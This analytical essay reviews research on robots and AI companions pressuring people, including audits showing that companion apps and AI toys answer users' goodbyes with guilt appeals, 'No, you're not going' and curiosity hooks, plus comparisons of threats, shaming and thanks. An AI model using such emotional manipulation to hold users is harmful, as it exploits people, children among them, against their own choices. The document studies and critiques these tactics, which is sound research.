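People will do a lot for an experiment even when no robot urges them to. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, a human experimenter asked people to strike a robot. All but three agreed, and 44 got up without protest, even though many felt bad about it. Asked why, participants cited the experimenter's authority and their belief that the blow was a necessary part of the study. People who rename files when a robot pushes them to may also be doing it for the sake of the experiment.

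Berzuk and colleagues write that studies of robots pressuring people are often scripted and staged to exaggerate the effect, and they cite the 2016 obedience paper as an example. Their criticism carries some weight because Young, who helped run the Manitoba experiments, is one of them. In the original experiment, a hidden operator in the next room controlled Nao and could answer participants' arguments. A robot that merely repeated itself might have been easier to ignore. But Haring and colleagues' robots worked without an operator and never answered questions, and they still got their ten minutes. A language model could now answer participants' arguments in place of an operator.

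Defenders have a good reply to the main objection, that people were obeying only the university. The same university backed both Jims, yet the robot did much worse than the man, so it matters who delivers the prods. This shows that a human has more influence than a robot, but not that the robot has any influence of its own. The 50 per cent who obeyed the server suggest that almost any device in the role might do. A fairer test would display the same four sentences on the participant's screen. If 46 per cent still stayed, the robot would have made no difference.

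They can also argue that a robot's authority counts even if it comes from the institution behind it. Robots outside the laboratory usually have an institution behind them too, and in Babel and colleagues' station study, people were more willing to move for pushy robots that they thought had more power. A patient who takes a pill because a hospital robot insists has complied, whether she was thinking of the robot or of the hospital. This argument works for robots in hospitals, stations and workplaces, but not for a vacuum cleaner that gives orders to its owner.

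### Leaving a laboratory and leaving a kitchen

Participants in Manitoba knew they were free to go, but leaving a laboratory is awkward. They had agreed to help, had set the time aside, and had to explain themselves to someone across the room who kept saying no. If they stayed, they faced only some boredom, for 80 minutes at most. It is hard to imagine any of them switching off the robot, Jim. In a kitchen, nobody has agreed to anything, and the robot will be back tomorrow with another demand. The owner can also walk out or press the off switch, as some people in Babel and colleagues' kitchen study said they would.

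Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams placed a large robot at the exit of a building, where it gave people instructions with forceful gestures and changes in its tone of voice. About 60 per cent complied, although nobody had told them it had any right to give orders. Those who complied thought it less aggressive than those who didn't. Perhaps the people who saw aggression resisted it, as the first view would predict, but people who had just obeyed may also have preferred to remember the robot as polite. A robot guarding a door also looks more official than a kitchen robot.

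Another method keeps the laboratory but removes most of the obligation to comply. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), participants finished a computer task and learned that the experiment was over. While they waited for their credits, a robot came in with a tablet and invited them to answer a voluntary questionnaire of 300 questions. The researchers counted how many questions each person agreed to answer. The study compared a tall robot with a short one and did not test insistence. But this method would test the second view far better than file renaming does if the robot asked again after a refusal, using firmer words with some people and repeating the same words with others, because participants would already have done everything the experiment required.

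### What the view predicts

If people give in even when they object, firm insistence after a refusal should win at least as much compliance as politely repeating the request. The first view predicts the opposite, and the two views differ most clearly on this comparison. Each further prod should also get some of the people who resisted the previous one to comply. People's irritation should be a poor predictor of whether they leave, and surveys should underestimate how many people will comply. Commands and threats should win more compliance than a neutral request, provided people believe the robot can carry out its threat.

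The view also predicts that a robot will get less compliance than a human who uses the same words, as happened in most of these experiments, and the least where people can end the encounter without explaining themselves. It allows for people losing trust in the robot even as they comply. If an employer found that a pushy robot kept people at their desks, but that they worked slowly and hoped never to see it again, supporters of both views would say they had expected it. To distinguish the views, experimenters need to count immediate compliance and then find out who agrees to a second session.

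## The view that emotional pressure works because people do not resist it

When a robot gives an order, people know it is pushing them, and the first two views disagree about what they do next. The third view holds that the tactics to worry about are those people don't feel a need to resist. A companion that sounds hurt, or says it has just one more thing to tell you, may keep people who would have walked away from a command, because they don't feel their freedom is threatened. Sam, the robot that matched its story to people's backgrounds, worked in roughly this way.

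If this view is right, the tactics people object to least should keep them engaged longest, and anger should be a sign that a tactic is failing. People who recognize a tactic should be harder to keep engaged. Complaints would also be a poor measure of harm, because the most effective tactics would produce few of them.

The main evidence comes from text chatbots, not robots. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how apps such as Replika and Character.ai, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support, respond when a user says goodbye. Saying goodbye, unlike closing a web page, gives the chatbot a chance to answer before the user leaves. Many of these apps earn money from adverts or subscriptions, so their makers have a reason to use that chance.

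### An audit of 1,200 goodbyes

The researchers first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. They searched three sets of real conversations for 60 common farewells, including "gtg" and "ttyl". A farewell appeared in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of those in each of two sets from newer AI companions. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, and among some of the longest, more than half did.

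For the audit, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, played the user in six popular companion apps. It exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, each time with a new account or a fresh conversation so that the app could not draw on earlier chats. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

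They judged 59 per cent of replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31 per cent. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the number was much larger than the team had expected (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025).

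The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("premature exit"). About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot ("emotional neglect"), and another fifth pressed the user to answer a question. About 16 per cent hinted that the user would miss something by leaving. In 13 per cent, the chatbot wrote as if the user could not leave without its permission, for example by pretending to grab their arm, and in 3 per cent it carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. These shares add up to 107 per cent, so some replies must have combined tactics.

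Such replies were common in the audit, but some were mild. A friend who says "You're leaving already?" may just be being polite. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random. Users write the characters on Character.ai, so one written as a jealous lover might object to a goodbye because that fits the role. It is unclear from the paper whether the companies intended these replies or the models learned them in training. Hints that the user would miss something held people longest in the experiment that followed, but they made up only about 6 per cent of all replies in the five apps. A company tuning its farewells to keep people would presumably have used such hints more.

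The tactics can also work only on people who say goodbye. If 12 to 23 per cent of conversations include a farewell and 37 per cent of farewells get a manipulative reply, only about 4 to 9 per cent of conversations would include such a reply. This estimate is rough because the two sets of figures come largely from different apps. The share would be higher among people who talk to their chatbots most.

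### Saying goodbye to Jessie

To find out whether these replies keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot they had built on GPT-4. A pop-up then told participants that the required time was over, asked them to send one of three farewells, and said that after Jessie answered they could leave or keep chatting for as long as they wanted. Jessie's answer differed between six groups of about 200 people. A button for ending the conversation then appeared, and anyone who didn't use it could continue for up to ten more minutes.

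The table shows how long people stayed after Jessie's answer and how many messages they sent, on average. The last column comes from a later experiment in which other people read the same lines and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Jessie's answer | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell: "Goodbye and take care." | 16 | 0.23 | 46 (with different wording) |
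| Curiosity hook: "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going." | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative answers kept people longer than the neutral farewell, by margins that chance would very rarely produce. The paper reports that they increased engagement "by up to 14×", a figure for the number of messages sent after the curiosity hook. But most people sent nothing after the neutral farewell, so even a few messages make a large ratio. On average, the hook added 3.4 messages and 82 seconds, and the extra time was about 9 per cent of a 15-minute chat.

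Those messages were also short. Going by the published averages, people wrote fewer than five words per message after the hook and about ten after the other manipulative answers. In total, they wrote 17.4 words after the hook and 16.1 after "No, you're not going", a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hook's lead therefore depends partly on whether one counts messages, seconds or words.

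A bigger problem is that the comparison answer, "Goodbye and take care", closes the conversation, while every manipulative answer leaves something open, such as a question or an unfinished thought. A friendly "Bye! Any plans for tonight?" would probably get replies too, without any emotional pressure. The experiment had no such group, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from manipulation and how much from Jessie giving people something to answer.

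A pop-up told participants to say goodbye, so they had not decided to leave on their own. Some may have been happy to keep chatting, or may have thought that hearing Jessie out was part of a paid task. This cannot by itself explain the differences between groups, because the neutral group got the same instructions. But it means we can learn little from the experiment about whether "one more thing" would keep someone who had to leave.

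### Curiosity, anger and the absence of guilt

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's answer, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. De Freitas and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. The method estimates how much an answer changed a feeling (*a*) and how much that feeling went with staying longer among people who had received the same answer (*b*). The part of the effect that runs through the feeling is then

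*a* × *b*.

For example, if the hook raised curiosity by 15 points and each point was associated with half a second more chatting, curiosity would account for 7.5 seconds of the extra chatting.

Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect on time, messages and words. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after all five manipulative answers, but none of the extra time, which suggests that angry people replied quickly and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. After "I need you!", the indirect effect through curiosity was negative, and the researchers suggest that the neediness may have led some people to leave sooner.

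These results support only part of the view. Curiosity led people to stay without feeling pushed, as the view predicts. But anger, which was supposed to mark the tactics that fail, was associated with more messages. The analysis found no role for guilt, which most people would associate with emotional pressure. The researchers had expected this, because guilt usually depends on closeness and participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes. Long-term users may well feel more guilt. The Harvard Gazette reports an earlier study in which De Freitas found that about half of Replika users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Guilt appeals spoken by a physical robot may also work differently.

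A follow-up with 1,160 people compared only the curiosity hook and the neutral farewell, after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The hook worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15, so it works even after a very short acquaintance. People who got the hook rated their curiosity 15 to 18 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who got the neutral farewell, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more.

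However, the analysis attributed only 6 or 7 seconds and about 0.3 messages of extra engagement to curiosity. If the hook's total effect was roughly the same as in the first experiment, curiosity accounts for less than a tenth of it. That share may be so small partly because people rated their feelings only afterwards and remembered them imperfectly. But the rest of the effect may have more to do with manners than with curiosity, since people ordinarily ask what it is when somebody says they have one more thing to say.

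### Polite goodbyes and protests

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had sent Jessie at least one more message, 50 for each manipulative answer. Three-quarters of these people said again that they were leaving. About 43 per cent replied politely, 31 per cent continued out of curiosity and 15 per cent reacted negatively. A reply could fall into more than one category.

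After the curiosity hook, all of them showed curiosity and only 4 per cent reacted negatively. After "No, you're not going", 33 per cent reacted negatively, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?" After the plea "I need you!", 54 per cent were polite and 21 per cent reacted negatively, including one person who told Jessie it was going to stop existing. One participant kept comforting a chatbot that said it feared being left alone, and told it to take care of itself.

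Time spent and messages sent are therefore poor measures of compliance. Someone who spends a minute telling Jessie that it is being creepy, or kindly explaining that they must go, has not done what it asked. Most people who answered the plea were refusing it. Only the hook clearly won compliance, because people only had to hear one more thing to comply. The angry replies to "No, you're not going" look like psychological reactance and support the view that pressure makes people resist, even though they are counted as engagement in the study.

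De Freitas and colleagues reasonably answer that politeness itself can keep people in the conversation, because each courteous goodbye gives the chatbot another chance to draw them back in. But in this experiment people seldom stayed long. Those who heard the plea stayed for 42 seconds on average, out of a possible ten minutes.

The curiosity hook also may not count as emotional pressure, because people who refuse it miss only what Jessie had to say. The best evidence that emotional pressure works because people do not resist it therefore concerns a tactic most people would call teasing, while the guilt appeal kept people for the shortest time of the five.

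### Which answers make people want to quit

In the last experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app from a fictional company called Companiona. They read a short exchange in which a user said they were leaving and the chatbot gave one of the answers in the table. The neutral farewell was now "Okay. That's all for now." The participants then rated how likely they were to stop using the app and to warn others about it.

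Restraint raised the intention to quit by 28 points and the needy plea raised it by 24, so both backfired, judging by what people said they would do later. Pressing for a response raised it by about 15. The curiosity hook and "You're leaving already?" made no significant difference. For the hook, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 points below the neutral farewell to 3 or 4 points above it, so the hook is unlikely to have put many people off. The intention to warn others followed the same pattern. It averaged 67 for restraint, 62 for the plea, and about 35 for both the hook and the neutral farewell.

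The hook is the strongest support for the view, because it kept people longest and was among the answers they minded least. The other four answers fit this pattern less neatly. "No, you're not going" kept people longer than any answer except the hook but made them the most eager to quit, so a company that looked only at time in the app would rate it a success.

Participants rated all five answers, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. They apparently noticed that the hook was a bit of a trick but didn't see that as a reason to leave. The researchers worry that subtle tactics work because people don't notice them, but people may also have reasonably judged that hearing one more thing is harmless. Supporters of the view could reply that a minute and a half at every goodbye adds up, and that people who read a single exchange cannot judge what a hundred would be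 like. But a user who hears "one more thing" every night may also learn to ignore it if it is never very interesting.

The experiment can't settle this because participants were rating a brand they had just heard of and an app they had never used. Even after a neutral farewell, their intention to quit was close to the middle of the scale. A lonely user who has talked to the same companion for a year might find "I need you" touching, or might find it harder to leave whatever they thought of the message. The researchers also didn't follow up with the people who had chatted with Jessie, so we don't know whether those who stayed longest would have come back.

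In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, the abstract of a talk with the same title as the 2025 paper, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity did less to keep people in the conversation when they perceived manipulative intent. De Freitas calls this a cognitive defence. It suggests that the hook works best on people who take it at face value, as the view predicts. The 2025 paper is a Harvard Business School working paper, and there appears to be no journal version or independent replication so far.

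### Toys that object when a child leaves

Some toys now contain similar chatbots, and a few of them object aloud when a user says goodbye. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the annual toy safety report of the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, describes how testers told three AI toys in various ways that they wanted to stop playing.

Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a face on its screen, sold for ages 5 to 10, objected most to testers leaving. When one asked, "Can I go now?", it looked scared, put its hands on its face, moved from side to side and suggested another activity. It told another tester who was leaving, "No, I'll stay with you as long as you want me to." It also said it would feel very sad if the tester went away, but only after the tester asked how it would feel.

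Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio for ages 3 to 12, sometimes cheerfully let testers go. At other times it said "Oh, no. Bummer" and proposed doing something fun together. When a tester asked to turn it off, it said it loved hanging out with them but told them to press the power button. Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy, told testers it was fine to go and that it would be there whenever they wanted to talk.

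Miko 3's scared face conveys the same message as "Please don't leave, I need you!", but a robot can act out distress, which a text chatbot can't. A five-year-old may also be less sure than an adult that the distress is fake. Grok's offer of something fun is closer to the curiosity hook, since it gives the child a reason to stay instead of making them feel bad about leaving.

Some apparent attempts by robots to keep users from leaving may have been errors. When a tester told Miko 3 that they wanted to play with their friends, the robot began playing a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the company meant this to draw children back. The robot may have misunderstood the tester, since it had also misheard its own name as the title of a shooting game.

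Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a second set of tests, with accounts set to ages 6 to 13. When a tester ignored a toy called Bondu, it sent several follow-up messages. Miko 3 agreed to talk all night. It also resumed a song twice after the tester had pressed the stop button, although Common Sense Media attributed this to a technical failure. In the same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn brought a Miko to a Senate hearing and complained that it says things like "please don't go!" and "take me with you," according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026).

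Both test reports show what the toys do, but adults did the testing, so neither shows whether children stay longer as a result. Murray and colleagues warn that the toys gave different answers to the same question and that the published replies are only a sample. They don't say how many goodbyes the toys objected to, so the toys' rate can't be compared with the 37 per cent for companion apps. A toy that accepts a goodbye after a few minutes also might not do so after an hour. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in PIRG's next round of tests, two of seven toys had safety filters that became less reliable as conversations went on.

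Some evidence suggests that children do resist these toys. *Kids go from curious to frustrated playing with AI-stuffed toys* (Schlosser, 2026) describes University of Washington research in which children quickly went from curious to frustrated to openly hostile once the toys started chatting. This counts against the idea that a friendly voice is enough to keep a child engaged. But a child who is fed up with a toy's chatter might still hesitate to leave a robot that looks frightened. Researchers could test this by programming the same robot either to say a plain goodbye or to look scared, then timing how long children take to leave. They would first have to decide whether it is acceptable to frighten or upset young children for the study.

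## Threats and commands compared with reasons, praise and polite requests

One view is that pressure makes people resist, so a threat lowers compliance. Another is that people give in anyway, and a threat lowers only their trust and approval. Testing these views requires the same robot to make the same request in several ways, while experimenters record both what people do and what they think of the robot. Few experiments have done this. Two of the broadest comparisons involve a jar of jelly beans and some imaginary suitcases.

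### Guessing jelly beans

In *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess*, Saunderson and Nejat (2019) asked 200 people to guess how many jelly beans were in a jar. Two small humanoid robots suggested different numbers, and each tried to persuade the participant to use its own. Each robot used one of ten tactics, chosen at random and adapted from research on how people gain one another's compliance. The tactics were six appeals (to feeling, logic, liking, cooperation, authority and exclusivity), a direct request, criticism, deceit and a threat.

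U of T Engineering, the news site of the University of Toronto's engineering faculty, describes some of what the robots said and did. The emotional robot said, "It would make me happy if you used my guess," and clutched its hands to its chest. The logical robot said its computer vision system could detect a certain number of beans, and pointed repeatedly at the jar as if counting. A friendly robot said "please" and "thank you" when asking, while a critical one told people they would be idiots not to take its guess.

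The researchers measured influence by how many people guessed the robot's exact number and how many guessed within 10 per cent of it. They also asked people whether they had used the robot's information. After the emotional appeal, 16 per cent guessed the exact number, 27 per cent came within 10 per cent, and 51 per cent said they had used the information. The logical appeal, which Saunderson had expected to win, came second, with 13 per cent guessing the exact number and 19 per cent coming within 10 per cent.

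Two summaries of this experiment emphasise different results but are compatible. Saunderson and Nejat conclude that emotional and logical tactics have more potential than the rest. Babel and colleagues cite the experiment as finding no difference between tactics in persuasiveness or trustworthiness, except that people rated the threat worst. Emotion and logic ranked highest, but no tactic was significantly more persuasive than another. If each robot made one appeal to each participant, there were about 40 appeals per tactic, so the difference between 16 and 13 per cent is about one person, and the gap between 27 and 19 per cent has a standard error of about 9 points. The ranking is a good reason to test the top two again, but it doesn't show whether a threat does better or worse than a request.

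People also had little reason to refuse, because someone who is unsure how many beans there are loses nothing by using a robot's number. A threat therefore restricts little freedom in this task. People who adopted the logical robot's number may have believed that it had counted the beans, which is closer to taking advice than to giving in.

Saunderson and Nejat (2022), in *Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction*, repeated the game with one robot using either the emotional or the logical tactic while the other behaved neutrally. The emotional robot had significantly more influence than the logical or the neutral one. Its happiness gave participants no information about what was in the jar, so the appeal must have worked in some other way. Part of the effect may have come from the robot's charm, since participants in the first experiment had greeted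 the emotional robot with "oohs" and "awws".

Age and gender made no significant difference in the second experiment. People in business, engineering and the physical sciences moved closer to the robots' numbers than people in the life sciences and humanities. This difference concerns the robots' influence in general, not a particular susceptibility to emotional appeals.

The second experiment left out threats. In a later experiment on authority, Saunderson and Nejat found that a robot was more persuasive when it offered rewards than when it announced penalties. This agrees with the poor ratings for the threat in the jelly-bean game, though a reward is harder to beat than a neutral request.

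### Fifteen tactics in two scenes

Babel and colleagues gave threats and commands a more demanding test, because their participants had something else to do. In the station study they were hurrying to put their luggage away, and in the kitchen study they had 15 minutes to get ready for a party. The 61 people in the station study were mostly students, with an average age of 24. The 93 in the kitchen study were aged 18 to 75, with an average age of 38. In each study, participants watched short videos of three robots driving towards them along a corridor and then read what the robot would say or do. Each participant rated two tactics that the researchers had classed as negative, two positive ones and one neutral one.

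Compliance was lower for negative tactics than for positive ones in both scenes. The researchers had expected negative tactics to raise compliance, as hard bargaining can between people. As they predicted, negative tactics also lowered acceptance and trust.

At the station, people gave the robot's threat to call security the lowest possible emotional rating and found it one of the most frightening tactics. They also felt the threatening robot controlled the situation. More people said they would move for it than for a robot that waited in silence, but the command "Step aside!" did no better than silence.

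In the kitchen, the robot threatened to go on strike. Neither this threat nor the command "Leave the kitchen!" got more compliance than simply saying that it would like to continue vacuuming, and about a third of participants refused to comply. Participants trusted the threatening robot least. Nine people said they would switch the robot off, all in response to negative tactics. When the robot used a positive or neutral tactic, four people refused by saying they would tell it to drive round them.

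The station study also tested robots that draw a crowd's attention to someone. In one version, the robot said, "Get out of the way, I have to clean here!" and grew louder so that more and more people noticed. In another, participants learned that if they moved, the robot would thank them for their support and people nearby would notice. When the robot used shaming, 41 per cent said they would move, compared with 86 per cent when it offered thanks. On a 7-point scale, acceptance averaged 2.6 for shaming and 5.1 for thanks.

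With about 20 raters for each version, the 45-point gap in compliance has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 19 to 71 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Onlookers were present in both versions, so they can't explain the gap. The shaming robot also gave an order sharply and without saying "please", so some of the difference may have come from that rather than from embarrassment.

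### Approval fell further than compliance

The two scenes differ in whether force lowers compliance or only approval. For each measure, Babel and colleagues report partial eta squared, the share of variation associated with the type of tactic (negative, neutral or positive) after setting aside steady differences between people. It runs from 0, where the tactic makes no difference, to 1, where it accounts for all the remaining variation.

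| Measure | Station | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Stated compliance | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Acceptance | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Trust | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Fear | 0.59 | 0.28 |

At the station, the type of tactic had a very large effect on opinions of the robot but a small one on whether people said they would move. In the kitchen, the effects on opinions and compliance were much closer in size. Travellers' acceptance of a tactic had no significant correlation with their compliance, so someone could think the robot outrageous and still say they would step aside. In the kitchen, the correlations between acceptance and compliance ranged from .39 to .46.

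These figures somewhat exaggerate the damage to approval. The researchers grouped the tactics by how pleasant or unpleasant participants had found them. Disliked tactics will naturally score low on acceptance, so part of that result comes from the grouping. Compliance was also measured with a single four-answer question, while acceptance was measured with several questions, and a cruder measure tends to show weaker effects. However, the compliance question was the same in both scenes, so its crudeness can't explain why the effect on compliance was nearly three times as large in the kitchen.

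The view that pressure makes people resist predicted this difference in compliance, since a household robot ranks as a servant and a station robot has something like an official role. It did not predict that opinions of the robot would worsen more at the station. The station results fit better with the view that people give in anyway, because travellers' disapproval had so little to do with what they said they would do. Even so, thanking people would have been a more effective way to get them out of the robot's way.

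It is less clear whether threats and commands reduce compliance. As a group, the negative tactics in the kitchen did significantly worse than the neutral ones. But the neutral group included reasons as well as the plain remark about vacuuming, and the researchers report only that the command and the threat did no better than that remark. The station study had no neutral request. Forceful requests clearly got less compliance than polite ones, and they got no more than a plain request in the one scene that included one.

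### Power in the station and at home

People who thought the robot held the power were more compliant at the station and less compliant in the kitchen. Each extra point in the robot's favour on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of a more compliant answer by about four for negative tactics at the station, and divided them by about four for positive tactics in the kitchen.

Babel and colleagues' explanation is that travellers have a reason to move for a station robot that seems to be in charge, especially if they feel that other people are watching, whereas a kitchen robot that seems to be in charge has overstepped its role as a servant. This would explain why people complied less with the kitchen robot when it seemed powerful, even when it asked nicely.

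The explanation is plausible, but people's decisions may have partly shaped their ratings, rather than the reverse. One of the questions was who had asserted themselves, and a traveller who has decided to step aside will naturally say the robot did. This alone would produce a positive correlation at the station. The same reasoning makes the kitchen result more puzzling, because an owner who refuses to leave has surely asserted herself. Perhaps she thought the robot was assertive for asking at all. The two scenes also had different participants and slightly different robots, so the comparison should be repeated before a company designs its robots around it.

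### The difference a few words make

A label such as "thanks" or "threat" can cover messages that people receive very differently. Some participants at the station complained that "Please clear the way. Thanks a lot!" sounded too dominant, even though it worked well, so the researchers wrote two versions for the kitchen. "I would be very grateful if you could leave the kitchen" was well received. "Thank you for leaving the kitchen" amounted to an order, because it thanked people for something they hadn't agreed to do. It got only 26 per cent compliance, about the same as the negative tactics.

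The difference between a reason and a threat can be just as small. The robot in the kitchen gave as its reason that there would be no clean kitchen for the party if it couldn't vacuum now. Its threat was to go on strike, which would also leave the kitchen dirty. Yet people accepted the reason as readily as the plain remark, and trusted the robot least when it made the threat. They seem to have objected more to the robot choosing to cause a bad outcome than to hearing about one. A pill-dispensing robot could probably warn a patient that her blood pressure will rise without provoking the hostility that a threat to report her would.

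Commands may do worse partly because they are short. "Step aside!" has no "please" or explanation, and Babel and colleagues acknowledge that their polite lines were longer. The shaming robot added a reason to its order but also grew louder to attract attention, so we can't tell from its poor result whether the reason helped. The food-delivery robot explained that the food would get cold, which may be why its order to let it go first mostly did better than silence.

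Some evidence also suggests that forceful wording can win more compliance than mild wording. In an experiment with a robot called SociBot, people chose a drink to serve to an imaginary alien, and the robot advised them to serve a different one. They complied more, but were also angrier, when the robot used phrases such as "you must" rather than "would you mind". This is what the second view predicts. But the choice of drink probably mattered little to participants, and in a related experiment reactance was stronger when participants were making the drink for themselves.

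Politeness doesn't always help either. Babel and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues (2017) in which a more polite health-care robot did not necessarily make people more willing to comply. The effect of humour was even less certain. The station robot promised good weather tomorrow if people cleared the way. The researchers list this tactic both among those that were neither effective nor accepted and among those they recommend for public places, which seem to contradict each other.

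Indirect wording looks more dependable. In a study where robots asked for favours, Saunderson and Nejat found that people trusted indirect requests more than direct ones and were more willing to help, whether or not the robot was familiar. But an indirect request still has to be clear. Babel and colleagues describe a small robot that tried to claim the right of way at a door by its movements alone. People gave way in only half of the encounters, and some said they would have liked it to ask.

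Less evidence supports praise than thanks, and praise did worse than negative feedback in Ham and Midden's work on household energy use. Negative feedback helps people who are trying to save electricity see when they are using too much, whereas being called idiots by a robot over a jar of jelly beans gave people no information about the jar.

Robots that compose their own words seem to persuade mainly by giving reasons. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), a Pepper robot running on a large language model tried to persuade people to change how they had divided a sum of money among three organisations. It gave reasons in almost every attempt. These were usually short and general, and it went into detail only when someone asked. It once thanked a participant, then suggested moving more of the money to global health, citing the urgency of health crises.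 Of its 36 suggestions, 32 named exact amounts, and the changes it proposed were fairly small. It was more assertive with some participants than with others, so a company that leaves the wording to a language model can't count on a consistent manner.

### Jokes, expertise and punishment

Some researchers classify a robot's tactics by the kind of power it uses. They follow the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, who traced one person's power over another to sources such as rewards, punishment and expertise. In *Social Power in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hashemian, Paiva and colleagues (2019) compared two of these sources in a choice people actually made.

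Each of 51 participants sat at a table with two identical robots and three identical boxes of coffee capsules. One robot praised the quality of the coffee in its box. The other told jokes, which the researchers regarded as a social reward. No robot promoted the third box, which stood in the middle. Participants didn't know what was in any of the boxes, so without the robots, about a third of them should have chosen each one. The researchers swapped the robots' voices between the two roles so that nobody would favour a tactic because of the voice.

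People saw the joker and the expert robot as differing in warmth and competence, but the two were similarly persuasive. This suggests that an entertaining robot can persuade as well as one that gives arguments, at least when nobody can check them. It is less clear that the jokes worked as a reward. Participants may have picked the joker's box because they liked the joker, or simply because a robot was promoting it. The researchers could have separated these explanations by having a third robot recommend the middle box in a single neutral sentence.

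Hashemian, Couto and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Reward/Punishment Strategies in the Persuasiveness of Social Robots*, then compared rewards with punishment and included a control condition. The robot succeeded in getting people to choose the less desirable of two options, which is a better test of influence than a choice between mystery boxes. Participants did not find the punishing robot colder or more uncomfortable to deal with than the rewarding one.

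This is the strongest evidence against the idea that penalties always provoke resistance, because people made a real choice and chose something worse. It also conflicts with Babel and colleagues' finding that participants had a low opinion of threats, but the two results may concern quite different things. A penalty in an experiment can be as mild as losing a small benefit, and people may accept it as one of the rules of the task. A traveller told that security is coming has agreed to no such rules. There was no significant difference in warmth or discomfort between the two tactics, but they may still have felt different, since a small difference is easy to miss.

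Hashemian (2023) concludes from three studies in *Building Persuasive Robots with Social Power Strategies* that exerting stronger power does not necessarily make a robot more persuasive. This counts against the simple view that more pressure brings more compliance. If a mild penalty works and a harsher one works no better, there is little reason for a robot to use the harsher one.

### Small groups and imagined threats

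Participants in Babel and colleagues' studies only read about a robot that would call security, and they knew that no guard would come. People tend to underestimate how readily they give in to pressure, and it is easy to promise in a questionnaire to move for a polite robot. Both would widen the measured gap between threats and politeness, so the real gap may well be smaller than 41 versus 86 per cent.

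A real encounter could also widen the gap, because an industrial cleaning machine that stops in front of someone's suitcases and threatens her loudly might make her much angrier than a line of text. Babel and colleagues argue that if people reject a threat even when they only imagine it, researchers can safely drop it and test the more promising tactics with real robots. This makes sense for a company that wants acceptable robots, but it would leave open whether threats work, which someone who wants to prevent manipulation needs to know.

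The groups were also too small to rank individual tactics. With about 20 raters per tactic, the station study had at least a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference in compliance only if the difference was about 44 percentage points or more. In the kitchen study, with about 32 raters per tactic, the difference had to be about 35 points. Neither study could reliably have detected that a threat got 15 points less compliance than a plain request, a difference that would matter a great deal to a cleaning company. Similarly, the lack of a clear difference between a command and a plain request doesn't show that they are equally effective.

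Low stakes also limit what the real choices can show. People who accept a robot's opinion about jelly beans or coffee give up almost nothing, and the station and kitchen scenes involved a minute or two of imaginary inconvenience. It isn't obvious which tactic would work best on a patient with serious doubts about a drug. She might need a much better reason than "I have to clean here", and she might resist a threat more fiercely or fear it more.

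The table's evidence ratings reflect all this. A result is rated "moderate" if it is supported by large effects or more than one comparison, and "weak" if it rests on a single small study or a trivial task.

| Tactic | Compliance | Trust | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Beat silence at the station and a plain remark in the kitchen; second in the jelly-bean game | As high as for polite tactics | Moderate, though mostly stated intention |
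| Polite request or apology | 86% for an apology at the station; both beat a plain remark in the kitchen | Highest for a polite request in the kitchen | Moderate, though mostly stated intention |
| Thanks | 86% at the station; 26% in the kitchen when the robot took agreement for granted | High at the station | Weak, because a few words change the result |
| Emotional appeal | Beat both logic and neutral behaviour in the jelly-bean game | Low for the station robot's "poor cleaner" plea | Moderate for harmless guesses, weak elsewhere |
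| Jokes | Similar to expert information in the coffee choice | Among the lowest of the positive tactics at the station | Weak |
| Public shaming | 41% at the station, compared with 86% for public thanks | Low | Weak on the size of the effect |
| Command | No better than silence at the station or a plain remark in the kitchen; beat mild wording in the alien-drink task | Low | Weak and mixed on compliance, moderate on trust |
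| Threat | Beat silence at the station; no better than a plain remark in the kitchen | Lowest of all in the kitchen | Weak on compliance, moderate on trust |
| Punishment in a real choice | Moved people towards a worse option | Not compared directly; no colder than a robot that gave rewards | Weak |

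## Whether guilt and pleading work when a robot uses them

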